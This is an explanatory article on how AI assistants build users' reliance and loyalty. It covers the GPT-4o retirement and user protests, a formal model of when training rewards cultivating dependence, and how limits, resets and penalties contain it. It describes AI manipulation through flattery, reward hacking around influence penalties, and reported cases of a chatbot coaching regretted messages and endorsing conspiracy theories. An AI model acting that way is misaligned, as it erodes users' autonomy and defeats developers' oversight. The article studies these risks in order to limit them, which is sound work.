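# Limiting AI relationships or penalizing measured influence: two ways to contain an AI's hold on people

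## What an influence reserve is, and two ways to contain it

An AI system that only gives advice still changes the world through the people who act on that advice. The more closely they follow it and the less they check it, the more the system's outputs determine what happens. Developers have two broad ways to limit this influence. They can restrict the features that lead people to trust and rely on a product, such as memory of past conversations or session length. Or they can estimate how far people already follow the system and train it on an objective that penalizes this influence.

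Suppose a driver moves to a new city and uses a navigation assistant for every trip. In the first month, she checks the map and sometimes chooses a different route. A year later, she follows every direction and can't find her way to work without her phone. She still owns the car and can switch the app off whenever she likes. But a small change in the app's output, such as a preference for roads that pass a certain petrol station, would now change where she drives, and she probably wouldn't notice.

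Influence, in this sense, is the extent to which a person's behaviour follows what an AI says rather than what the person would have done anyway. If the driver would have taken the ring road regardless, an instruction to take it has no influence on that trip, however promptly she obeys. Influence therefore can't be measured from her behaviour alone, because it depends on what she would have done without the instruction.

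An influence reserve is the trust, loyalty or dependence that an AI has built up in people, whether or not anyone intended it, and that the AI or its owner could later draw on. The AI's reserve with the driver exists even on days when she stays at home, and even if every route so far has been the best one for her.

### Persuasion, dependence and loyalty

A chatbot that talks a voter out of an opinion in ten minutes has influenced him through persuasion, which can work even on people who distrust the speaker. If he has no more regard for the chatbot afterward than he had before, it has built no influence reserve and would have no added advantage the next time it tried to persuade him.

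Dependence means that a person can no longer do something without the system, or can do it only with great difficulty or expense. The driver depends on her assistant even if its voice irritates her. Loyalty is a readiness to favour or defend the system, and it doesn't require practical reliance. Someone may write good emails unaided and still protest when a company withdraws the model he has been chatting with every evening.

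Dependence, loyalty and persuasion require different tests, so anyone who checks a safeguard has to know which one to look for. Taking the assistant away for a week exposes dependence, since a driver who relies on it for directions will miss turns. To find loyalty, one could offer a substitute that works equally well and see who refuses it. A survey of opinions before and after a conversation detects persuasion, but it would miss the driver's dependence.

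A penalty on an AI's own resources can miss all of this. Suppose developers lower a system's score for every account, permission or unit of computing power it acquires. The navigation assistant has the same resources after a year as on the first day, one app and a loudspeaker, so its penalty would not grow even though the driver has changed. Developers could define the system's power more broadly, to include what other people will do when it tells them to. But then they would have to estimate its influence, which would turn the penalty on resources into a penalty on influence.

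### A limit and a penalty

A structural limit is a feature of the deployment, set from outside the conversation, that restricts how influence can build up. For example, the maker of the navigation app might have it show only a plain map, without spoken directions, on every fifth trip, so that the driver keeps some ability to find her own way. The setting is in the app's code, so nothing the assistant tells her can change it. The limit works without measuring how dependent she is, but for the same reason it withholds just as many spoken directions from a driver who already knows the city well.

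The alternative works through training. When developers train a system by trial and error, they score the results of its actions with a number called the reward. The objective is the quantity that training increases, usually the sum of rewards over time. The policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts it. Later rewards normally count for less, because each round of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35% of its full value; with γ at 0.5, it counts for about 0.1%. An objective with γ close to 1 can therefore favour a policy that makes the system slightly less useful now in order to build reliance that brings more reward later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this trade-off formally.

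An influence penalty is a term in the AI's objective that lowers its reward in proportion to its estimated influence. Suppose the navigation assistant earns 10 points when the driver arrives on time. Its developers estimate that she follows the assistant rather than her own judgement on 60% of her turns, and they subtract 5 points times that share, which leaves 7 points. A version that got her there equally fast while helping her learn the streets, so that the estimate fell to 20%, would earn 9 points.

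The estimate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can observe directly. Proxies tend to suffer from the Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for once training optimizes against it. If the developers estimate influence by counting how often the driver obeys a spoken instruction, training can favour a policy that speaks less and greys out all the streets off its chosen route. The penalty then shrinks even though she still drives the same route. The silent fifth trip has no score for training to push down, but a greyed-out map would get around that limit too if the limit's designers had thought only of the voice.

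### The retirement of GPT-4o

Navigation is a simple example because the stakes are low and people don't get attached to maps. The best documented case of people's attachment bearing on a developer's decision about a model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days from its release to its retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the first 451 of them as the chatbot's default model.

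Those 451 days ended on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from its consumer apps. Old conversations would open in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out that users got no deprecation period. Protest followed within hours, much of it under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o (update reproduced in Willison, 2025). The restoration covered only paying users, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI planned to watch how many people used the model to decide when to retire it.

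In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models users depended on in their work was "a mistake." He also told the newsletter Platformer that the company had not considered the parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) some users had formed, though he thought few people had intense ones.

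On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It added that it had since worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. (If that percentage counts people on the free plan, who could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among those who could.) Custom chatbots in business and education accounts kept GPT-4o until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

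GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after it lost its place as the default, almost all of them because OpenAI reversed its decision when users demanded it. OpenAI's statement attributes the reversal partly to attachment and partly to practical dependence, and no one outside the company can say how much each mattered. Users' hold on the model's fate was limited, since OpenAI went ahead with the February retirement even though, as Wu found, posting under the hashtag peaked around then. By that time OpenAI also faced pressure against keeping the model. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026) describes several lawsuits over GPT-4o, including allegations of wrongful death. The campaign continued after the retirement, and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes supporters asking OpenAI to publish the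 model's weights, the trained numbers that would let others run it.

### What users said they had lost

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers coded each post by hand. They found relational attachment, where the writer treats the model as a companion, in 402 posts and instrumental dependency, Lai's term for practical reliance, in 192. Both appeared in 93 posts, which leaves 309 with attachment alone and 99 with dependency alone. This supports treating loyalty and dependence as separate, even though they overlap.

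The counts describe only the people who posted. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of the total. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

How a model is withdrawn may also affect how users react. Of the 31 posts that described the change in openly coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Expressions of grief and attachment showed no similar rise. Lai treats this as suggestive because there were so few posts, but it fits the idea that some of the anger was about how the model was removed and would have followed the abrupt loss of any valued product.

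Wu's later and much larger collection suggests similar motives, but its coding is weaker. It contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% appealed to trust or the continuity of a relationship, 29% to users' rights and 28% to the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could count under two headings). A language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts. Wu's reliability checks are unfinished and so far cover only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

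The apparent rate of attachment also varies with the language users write in. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, and one person coded it with the help of a language model. Naito's more useful argument is that once users are attached to a model, changing it becomes harder, both commercially and politically, even when the change is for safety. If that is right, a developer who sets limits only after users protest is acting too late.

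None of this shows that GPT-4o sought loyalty. Lai, Wu and Naito worked from public posts, which can't show what the model's training rewarded or whether any of its replies served to secure its own future. A warm style can win people over without any such aim. The posts also show little influence in the strict sense of people acting on advice. Lai's coders had a category for over-reliance on the model in making decisions, and only one post fell into it. The case documents a reserve and a company that took account of it, but nobody has shown that the model drew on that reserve.

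The complaints weren't necessarily mistaken, since many were about lost tools. One of Lai's posters had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a heavy blow. A subscriber quoted by Daring Fireball had assigned different models to different jobs and lost the whole arrangement overnight. The count of 192 is a poor measure of such cases because Lai's codebook includes feeling understood and validated under instrumental dependency. The code for feeling understood and validated applied to 143 posts, while the code for productivity and automation applied to 55.

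Only one study has directly tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about emotional difficulties, five times each, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores ranged from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10, with no statistically significant difference. Recognition of a crisis improved from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had misread a change in safety behaviour as a loss of empathy. Their data are too limited to establish this, because they tested GPT-5-mini and not the full GPT-5, and scores so close to the top of the scale leave little room for a difference to appear. Ten scripted turns also leave out the shared history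 and the carefully tuned prompts that users said they had lost.

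## Working out when an assistant gains by building reliance

A formal model can show when an objective favours building reliance. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, an August 2026 preprint by Adam Oberman of McGill University, describes one person who takes advice over repeated rounds from one AI that can only send messages.

The central quantity is the influence coefficient, ε, which is the current probability that the person does what the AI's message directs in a given round. Otherwise, they do what they would have done anyway. The coefficient ranges from 0, where the person ignores the AI completely, to 1, where the AI in effect chooses their actions.

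Reliance changes from one round to the next according to this equation:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is the strength of cultivation, or how much a message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is the headroom, the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. If reliance ε is 0.5 and a message has η = 0.1, reliance rises to 0.55 without decay, or to 0.525 if δ is 0.05. An AI that cultivated in every round would push reliance toward η/(η + δ), which is two thirds in this example.

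The AI chooses between two kinds of message. An answer is as useful as possible, builds no reliance and earns approval q. A cultivating message builds reliance but is slightly less useful, and earns q − c. For example, the navigation assistant's answer might be a plain direction, while a cultivating message might add chatty reassurance that the driver needn't bother with road signs. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on the AI second-guess the same reply less and rate it higher, so both kinds of message also earn a bonus of αε.

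### When a cultivating message pays for itself

Suppose the AI cultivates once and then answers forever. It loses c in the current round. In the next round, reliance is higher by η(1 − ε), so approval is higher by αη(1 − ε). The extra approval continues in every later round, but decay multiplies it by 1 − δ each time and discounting multiplies it by γ. Adding up that series and subtracting the cost gives the net gain from one cultivating message:

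γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) − c

The gain is largest when ε is 0, since all the headroom is still there. Setting it to zero at that point and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

If γ is at or below γ*, the best policy is to answer every time, and any existing reliance fades at rate δ. If γ is above γ*, cultivating pays at first. Each cultivating message uses up some headroom, so the next one gains less, until the gain no longer covers the cost. Without decay, this happens at the stopping level:

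ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

Oberman also proves that, without decay, the best policy is to send all the cultivating messages at the start. While reliance is below ε̂, moving a cultivating message one round earlier always raises the total, because the extra approval starts sooner.

With α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and no decay, the threshold γ* is 0.5. The table shows what happens just above it, at γ = 0.55.

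| Cultivating message | ε before | ε after | Discounted later approval | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.271 | 0.099 | 0.100 | −0.001 |

The AI therefore cultivates for two rounds and answers from then on. At γ = 0.45, even the first cultivating message would lose the AI 0.1 and gain it only 0.082, so the AI would never send it. The stopping level rises quickly with γ, to 1/3 at γ = 0.6, 8/9 at 0.9 and about 0.99 at 0.99.

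Weaker messages raise the threshold. With η = 0.01 and everything else unchanged, γ* is about 0.909, so only a very patient objective favours cultivation. But such an objective favours a lot of it. At γ = 0.95, the formulas imply 64 cultivating messages in a row, which bring ε to about 0.47. (More persuasive systems would have a higher η and so a lower threshold.)

When reliance decays, the AI has to keep rebuilding it, which changes the pattern. Oberman has no general proof for this case but computed results for four sets of values. In one of them, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the best policy is to cultivate reliance forever, and reliance settles at two thirds.

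These results describe the best policy for a given objective, which training may not produce. They also depend on γ, the weight the objective gives to future reward. If developers train a model only on ratings of single replies, γ is effectively zero, and cultivation reduces the model's total reward whenever it lowers approval of the current reply. Oberman links higher values of γ to products with long memory and long relationships, so the same reward could produce plain answers in one product and cultivation in another.

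### Why a check at launch fails

Suppose that before release, a safety reviewer confirms that people currently ignore the AI, so that ε, the share of behaviour that follows its advice, is 0. She also adds a rule that no message may shift a person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Oberman shows that every message passes this test. Since a share 1 − ε of behaviour doesn't follow the advice, no message can change the probability of any outcome by more than ε. The rule therefore doesn't stop ε from rising. With c = η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the best policy raises it from 0 to 0.89 in 21 messages.

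She could tighten the rule by holding every message to the level of ε at launch, but then she would have to keep estimating ε after release instead of checking once. Inspecting messages for how far they push people would also miss some cultivation. The navigation assistant can recommend the road the driver would have taken anyway and still, through its tone, make her less likely to check the next recommendation. That message doesn't change today's trip, so no limit on how far each message may push the driver would catch it.

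A better formula based on the launch value wouldn't help either. Oberman shows that for any starting level below 1 and any ceiling on the loss short of total loss, some γ is high enough for the loss to eventually exceed the ceiling. A certificate therefore can't ignore γ. When γ is below γ*, reliance never grows under the best policy, so the result doesn't mean that every deployment ends badly. A useful launch review would record how long the AI remembers people and how far into the future its objective extends. It could also confirm limits that the conversation can't change, such as a cap on influence or a regular reset.

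### Channel loss and displacement

An AI's influence can harm a person in two ways that need different remedies. Channel loss is what a person can no longer guarantee for themselves because part of their behaviour follows the AI. Displacement is the harm the AI has already done by steering the world into a worse state, which remains after the influence ends.

Oberman defines the guarantee as the most a person can secure through their own choices, whatever the AI says. In his simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Without the AI, they always choose the hard one. If the AI always recommends the easy one and ε is 0.19, they can secure only 0.81 per round, so the channel loss is 0.19. This loss disappears as soon as ε returns to 0, because each round is a new choice.

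Small amounts of influence can cause larger losses when choices have lasting effects. In general, the channel loss over the whole future is at most ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, a person who gets 1 in every round has a total discounted value of 10. If ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 5, and in many situations it would be far smaller.

To illustrate displacement, Oberman uses a world with a good state worth 1 per round and a bad state that is worth 0 and that nobody can leave. If ε stays at 0.05 and every message pushes toward the bad state, the chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds is about 8%. Withdrawing the AI at that point ends its influence but doesn't change which state the person is in. A cap on ε limits channel loss but doesn't prevent displacement.

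Some real harms look like displacement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the AI had written or coached, and many regretted it immediately. In another cluster of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the AI endorsed, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Deleting the app the next day wouldn't undo any of this. Such cases were very rare in the data, and the study could detect them only when users described the consequences in the same conversation.

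A person's total loss is displacement plus channel loss, minus a credit for a benevolent adviser. The credit is the difference between what the person can achieve given the AI's actual messages and what they could guarantee against the worst ones. Suppose ε is 0.6 and the AI always recommends the hard task the person values. They get 1 every round, but could guarantee only 0.4 if the advice turned bad. The channel loss and the credit are both 0.6, and the total loss is zero.

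The guarantee is still 0.4, however kind the adviser is. Counting this as a loss of power is a moral choice. Oberman takes it from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reasonably reject this view and look only at the total. But advisers can change, as ChatGPT's users found when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o overnight. Anyone checking a deployment should record the guarantee separately, because the total can be zero both for a person who relies on a kind adviser and for one who relies on nobody.

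### How well the assumptions hold

#### One number for all reliance

The driver may follow all of the assistant's directions and still ignore its restaurant tips. Oberman calls the single ε a caricature, and experiments suggest that ε varies a lot even within one kind of task. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students 30 reasoning questions with two possible answers each. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and answered again.

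When students were unsure of their first answer (23% confident on average) and the model gave a different one, about 89% switched to the model's answer. In a later experiment with questions that students had answered correctly with 95% average confidence, fewer than half switched. Neither group received feedback on which answers were right. A safeguard designed around one average ε would therefore be inaccurate for both groups.

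The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that people who can do this can guarantee themselves at least as much as the model allows, so the model may overstate their loss.

#### Reliance that ignores the quality of advice

In the reliance equation, bad advice builds as much reliance as good advice if η is the same. Oberman chose this assumption deliberately, so that his guarantees hold however poor the advice is. Jones and colleagues tested a similar assumption by varying whether the assistant had been right in all or none of its four earlier conversations with a student.

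When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant's record strongly affected whether they followed it. In the experiment that assigned feedback at random, 67% of students who received feedback adopted the assistant's final, false answer if it had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. The assumption is therefore most plausible for advice whose results come late or never, such as advice about careers or relationships. It is less plausible for navigation, since a driver sent into a dead end finds out at once, though she may never learn that a slightly shorter route existed.

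The results fit less well with the idea that reliance starts low and grows. Without feedback, students' willingness to adopt the assistant's answers showed no clear trend over the five conversations, and Jones and colleagues conclude that trust begins high and falls only when people see mistakes. If so, the AI has less incentive to cultivate reliance, because reliance has less room to grow. Starting from ε = 0.5, with c = η = 0.1 and no decay, the AI gains from cultivation only if γ is above about 0.67. But at that starting point, the person has already lost half of their guarantee before the AI cultivates anything. Five conversations of about a minute each also can't rule out slow growth over months.

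#### An assumed approval bonus

Without the bonus α, no objective of this kind rewards building reliance. The best available evidence on this comes from more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. But ratings were well below average when users had already acted on the AI's scripts or moral verdicts, often because they regretted doing so.

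These ratings are a poor measure of α because they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The bonus may also be missing from the reward used in training. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people like and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues used such a model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering.

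The assumed cost, c, may be the weaker part of the model. In a live experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree with the user, higher in quality than other replies. They also trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to return. If flattery builds both reliance and approval, c is zero or negative. The patience threshold then disappears. Even an objective based only on the current reply favours cultivation, so shortening the relationship wouldn't remove the incentive.

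#### No change in what the person wants

The model scores every outcome by what the person wanted at the start, but those wants may change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who felt more distress at parting from an AI were also more interested in future AI companionship, though this is only a correlation.

#### No loss of skill through disuse

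The model's baseline is how well the person could do alone at the start, and it treats that ability as fixed. Experiments suggest that the ability does change, at least in the short run. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomized experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension with 1,222 participants. Their performance improved at first with AI help, but dropped sharply once the help was gone.

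Other evidence is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. They chose whether to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. A widely discussed medical study found that experienced endoscopists detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons for doubt: the study covered only 19 endoscopists, the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

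Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show how people could lose skill over time even if the AI has no incentive to build reliance. In their model, skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and people delegate more when the AI's work is better than their own. The model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. In the default case, the AI performs at half the maximum skill level. A person who starts at that same level ends up fully skilled if they initially delegate slightly less than a third of their tasks, but ends up with no skill if they delegate slightly more than a third. Huang and Vishnoi use the model to illustrate how such a system behaves and haven't fitted it to data on real people. But if it is roughly right, removing the incentive to build reliance wouldn't be enough to protect people's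 skills.

Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, can use GPS. In their view, deskilling disempowers people only when they needed the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The driver who can't find her way to work without the app has lost little if the app is reliable, but more if she can no longer tell when its route is wrong.

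### Which quantities a developer could measure

A developer can estimate ε for a given task with the method of Jones and colleagues, by recording what people would do, giving them advice and counting how many switch. Some people would change an uncertain answer anyway, so the estimate must allow for this. In their first experiment, 79% switched, but they expected 40% to switch by chance, which would make ε about 0.65. Repeating the test over months would show how fast reliance grows, and repeating it after a break would show how fast it fades. However, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

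The cost c is easier to measure. Developers could randomly give new users either plain or reliance-building replies and compare the ratings. To measure α, they would need to show identical replies to people who differ in reliance. They would have to create that difference through random assignment, because people who choose to rely on a product probably liked it more to begin with. Tests of unaided performance before and after a period of use would detect lost skill. Changes in what people want are harder to assess, since a survey can record that someone's goals have changed but not whether they would endorse how it happened.

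Developers choose the discount factor γ when they set up training, but the whole process may favor longer-term results than that value suggests. For example, if a company keeps whichever version of a model retains the most subscribers after six months, that selection also rewards reliance whose benefits come later.

These measurements would have to be precise to show whether an objective favours cultivation. With α = 1, η = 0.01 and no decay, the patience threshold is 0.909 at a cost of 0.1 and 0.5 at a cost of 0.01. An objective with γ = 0.8 lies between those thresholds, so a developer who can't distinguish the two costs can't tell whether it favours cultivation.

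## Choosing structural limits

A developer who can't precisely measure the losses and gains from cultivation can still restrict the conditions under which reliance grows. The main options are limits on session length, on the AI's memory, on the share of decisions it may inform, on companionship personas, and on output meant to persuade people or keep them talking. They change different quantities in Oberman's model, so a developer can't simply swap one for another.

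### What each limit changes

A session limit sets τ, the number of rounds before a conversation ends. If reliance then falls back to its starting level, the AI has fewer rounds to make up for what it loses by sending a cultivating message. The developer can enforce the limit with a message counter, without knowing anything about the person's reliance.

An assistant that remembers the driver's late arrivals and her dislike of motorways can tailor its reassurance to her, which probably raises η, the reliance that each cultivating message builds. Memory also lets one conversation carry on from the last, which lengthens the period over which cultivation can be worthwhile. But even if the navigation app's memory is erased every night, the driver still remembers the app and may follow it without checking the next morning.

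Restricting the share of decisions that the AI may inform caps ε, the share of behaviour that follows its advice. Suppose the navigation app draws a random number before each trip and gives directions on one trip in fifty, on average. Even if the driver obeys every direction, only about 2% of her trips follow the app. The AI must not control the draw, or it could save its directions for the trip that matters most. The cap also fails if she learns a route from the app and repeats it on trips when the app gives no directions.

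A companionship persona gives a system a name, a backstory or apparent feelings. Removing it is mainly meant to reduce loyalty, and therefore α, the extra approval that reliant people give to the same reply. But removing the persona alone is unlikely to bring α to zero. GPT-4o came without a backstory, and many of its users still treated it as a companion.

Rules against persuasive or engagement-seeking output are meant to lower η directly. For example, a developer might forbid emotional appeals when a user says goodbye. A person or another model then has to judge each message, including its tone, because even harmless advice can build reliance.

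### What a cap guarantees

Suppose nothing in the interaction can raise influence above a cap, written ε̄. The bound on channel loss from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* then holds permanently, with ε̄ in place of ε:

ε̄/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because the AI gets a chance to redirect the person in every round. The other is there because a single redirection can affect all later rounds. (The model uses the same γ to discount the person's outcomes and the AI's rewards.)

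At γ = 0.95, a person who gets 1 in every round has a total discounted value of 20. A cap of 0.02 limits the channel loss to 8 out of 20. A cap of 0.05 or higher allows a loss of the full 20, so it guarantees nothing. The cap has to be lower than 1 − γ to guarantee anything, so at γ = 0.99 a cap of 0.02 would be too high.

The loss comes closer to this bound when the effects of a choice last longer. With γ = 0.95 and a cap of 0.02, a person who makes a fresh choice every round can lose at most 0.4 out of 20. In Oberman's example with a bad state that nobody can leave, a person still in the good state has a channel loss of about 5.5. Developers should therefore set much tighter caps for advice about debt or surgery than about restaurants.

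A cap is enforceable only if it limits something observable. Nobody can observe ε directly, so a rule that influence must stay below 2% would require repeated tests on users, and the cap would be only as reliable as those tests. The share of decisions is a workable substitute in a navigation app, which can log every trip and spoken direction. It works much less well for a general chatbot, because nobody knows how many decisions a user makes in a day or which of them a conversation affected.

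Unless the cap is very low, it also leaves the incentive to cultivate in place. With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the first cultivating message earns 0.19 in later approval at a cost of 0.1. A cap of 0.02 allows that message, so the best policy still includes it. Training would also reward any way around the cap that the developer had overlooked.

Oberman's guarantee covers one relationship at a time. If an assistant advises a million people and each follows it on 2% of decisions, it can still redirect about 20,000 people at once. That could decide a close vote, even though each voter has lost very little.

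### When a reset removes the motive

A reset returns influence to a starting level after every τ rounds. A cultivating message in the first round of a session costs c immediately and then raises approval by αη in each of the remaining τ − 1 rounds. If influence starts at zero and doesn't decay during the session, Oberman shows that the AI has nothing to gain from cultivation as long as

τ ≤ 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ

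Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ε̂ is the stopping level for a relationship without resets.

With γ = 0.95, η = 0.01, c = 0.1 and α = 1, ε̂ is about 0.47 and the right-hand side is about 15.6. In a 15-round session, the first cultivating message adds 0.097 to later approval, slightly less than c. In a 16-round session it adds 0.102, so cultivation produces a net gain.

Enforcing this limit only requires counting rounds, but choosing its length requires an estimate of c, the cost of cultivation. If c is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the longest session that removes the motive for cultivation falls from 15 rounds to 6. If c is zero, as may be true of flattery, any session of two or more rounds rewards cultivation.

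Oberman's reset also assumes that the person's reliance falls between sessions, which a memory wipe can't ensure. But the assistant's motive to cultivate reliance depends only on the approval that its objective counts. If developers score each session separately in training, and give no message credit for approval in later sessions, the calculation for τ is at least as strict against cultivation. The driver might start each morning as reliant as she was the night before, but the objective would no longer reward the assistant for making her so. This works only if the company doesn't choose between versions of the model by how many subscribers they retain.

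A cap limits how much the person can lose, whatever the AI's policy is. A reset makes a harmful policy unrewarding but doesn't limit the damage if the AI follows it anyway.

### Harm that both leave in place

Neither a cap nor a reset undoes displacement. Oberman describes a world with a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. If influence there stays at a cap of 0.02 and every message pushes toward the bad state, the chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds is about 36%.

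Resets can fail faster. Suppose influence returns to zero before each session, but every message builds reliance with η = 0.01 and pushes the person toward the bad state. The person then has about a 65% chance of being in the bad state after a single 15-round session. The reset removes the AI's reward for building reliance, but the AI may still build it for another reason or as a side effect of its style.

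Oberman leaves open which deployment limit would bound displacement. One candidate is to bar the AI from informing decisions that are hard to reverse. Another is a delay, such as holding AI-written messages overnight before sending them. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data immediately regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, and an overnight hold might have prevented some of that harm.

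Loss of skill also needs a separate remedy, because a reset at best makes people willing to decide alone again, without restoring their ability to decide well.

### Objectives that ignore changes in the user

Developers can also change which rewards the AI gets credit for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving no credit for reward that an AI obtains by changing a sensitive part of the world, such as a user's preferences. To score an action, developers estimate how the user would have developed if the AI had followed some default policy, and they calculate the reward as if that had happened. Chatty reassurance would still make the navigation assistant somewhat less useful, but approval that came from the driver's added reliance wouldn't count. The assistant would then gain nothing by cultivating reliance, at any γ. An influence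 penalty, by contrast, would also lower the reward when reliance arose as a side effect.

Such side effects can be substantial. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, but preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Users' loyalty to the platform changed about as fast as before because the researchers left it unprotected, considering it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. A developer worried about influence reserves would have to protect it. The method also depends on a believable simulation of how users would otherwise have changed, since experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step.

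### Limits in force

Lawmakers have relied mostly on notices. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), and applies to users of any age. Its requirements are in two sections of the state's business law, *Notifications* (2025) and *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025).

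China's interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the measures in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties, and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* also includes a requirement to give users a convenient way to leave.

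Character.AI, an app where people design characters and chat with them, set a stricter limit itself. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

| Rule | What it restricts or requires | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | A reminder at least every three hours of continuing interaction to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | Users the operator knows are minors |
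| California, SB 243 | A protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content; a notice that the chatbot isn't human if it could mislead a reasonable person | All users |
| New York's companion law | A notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours; a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | All users of AI companions |
| China's interim measures | Measures against addiction, safety assessments, content requirements, a convenient exit | Users in China, with added protection for minors and elderly people |
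| Character.AI's own rule | No open-ended chat with characters | Users under 18 |

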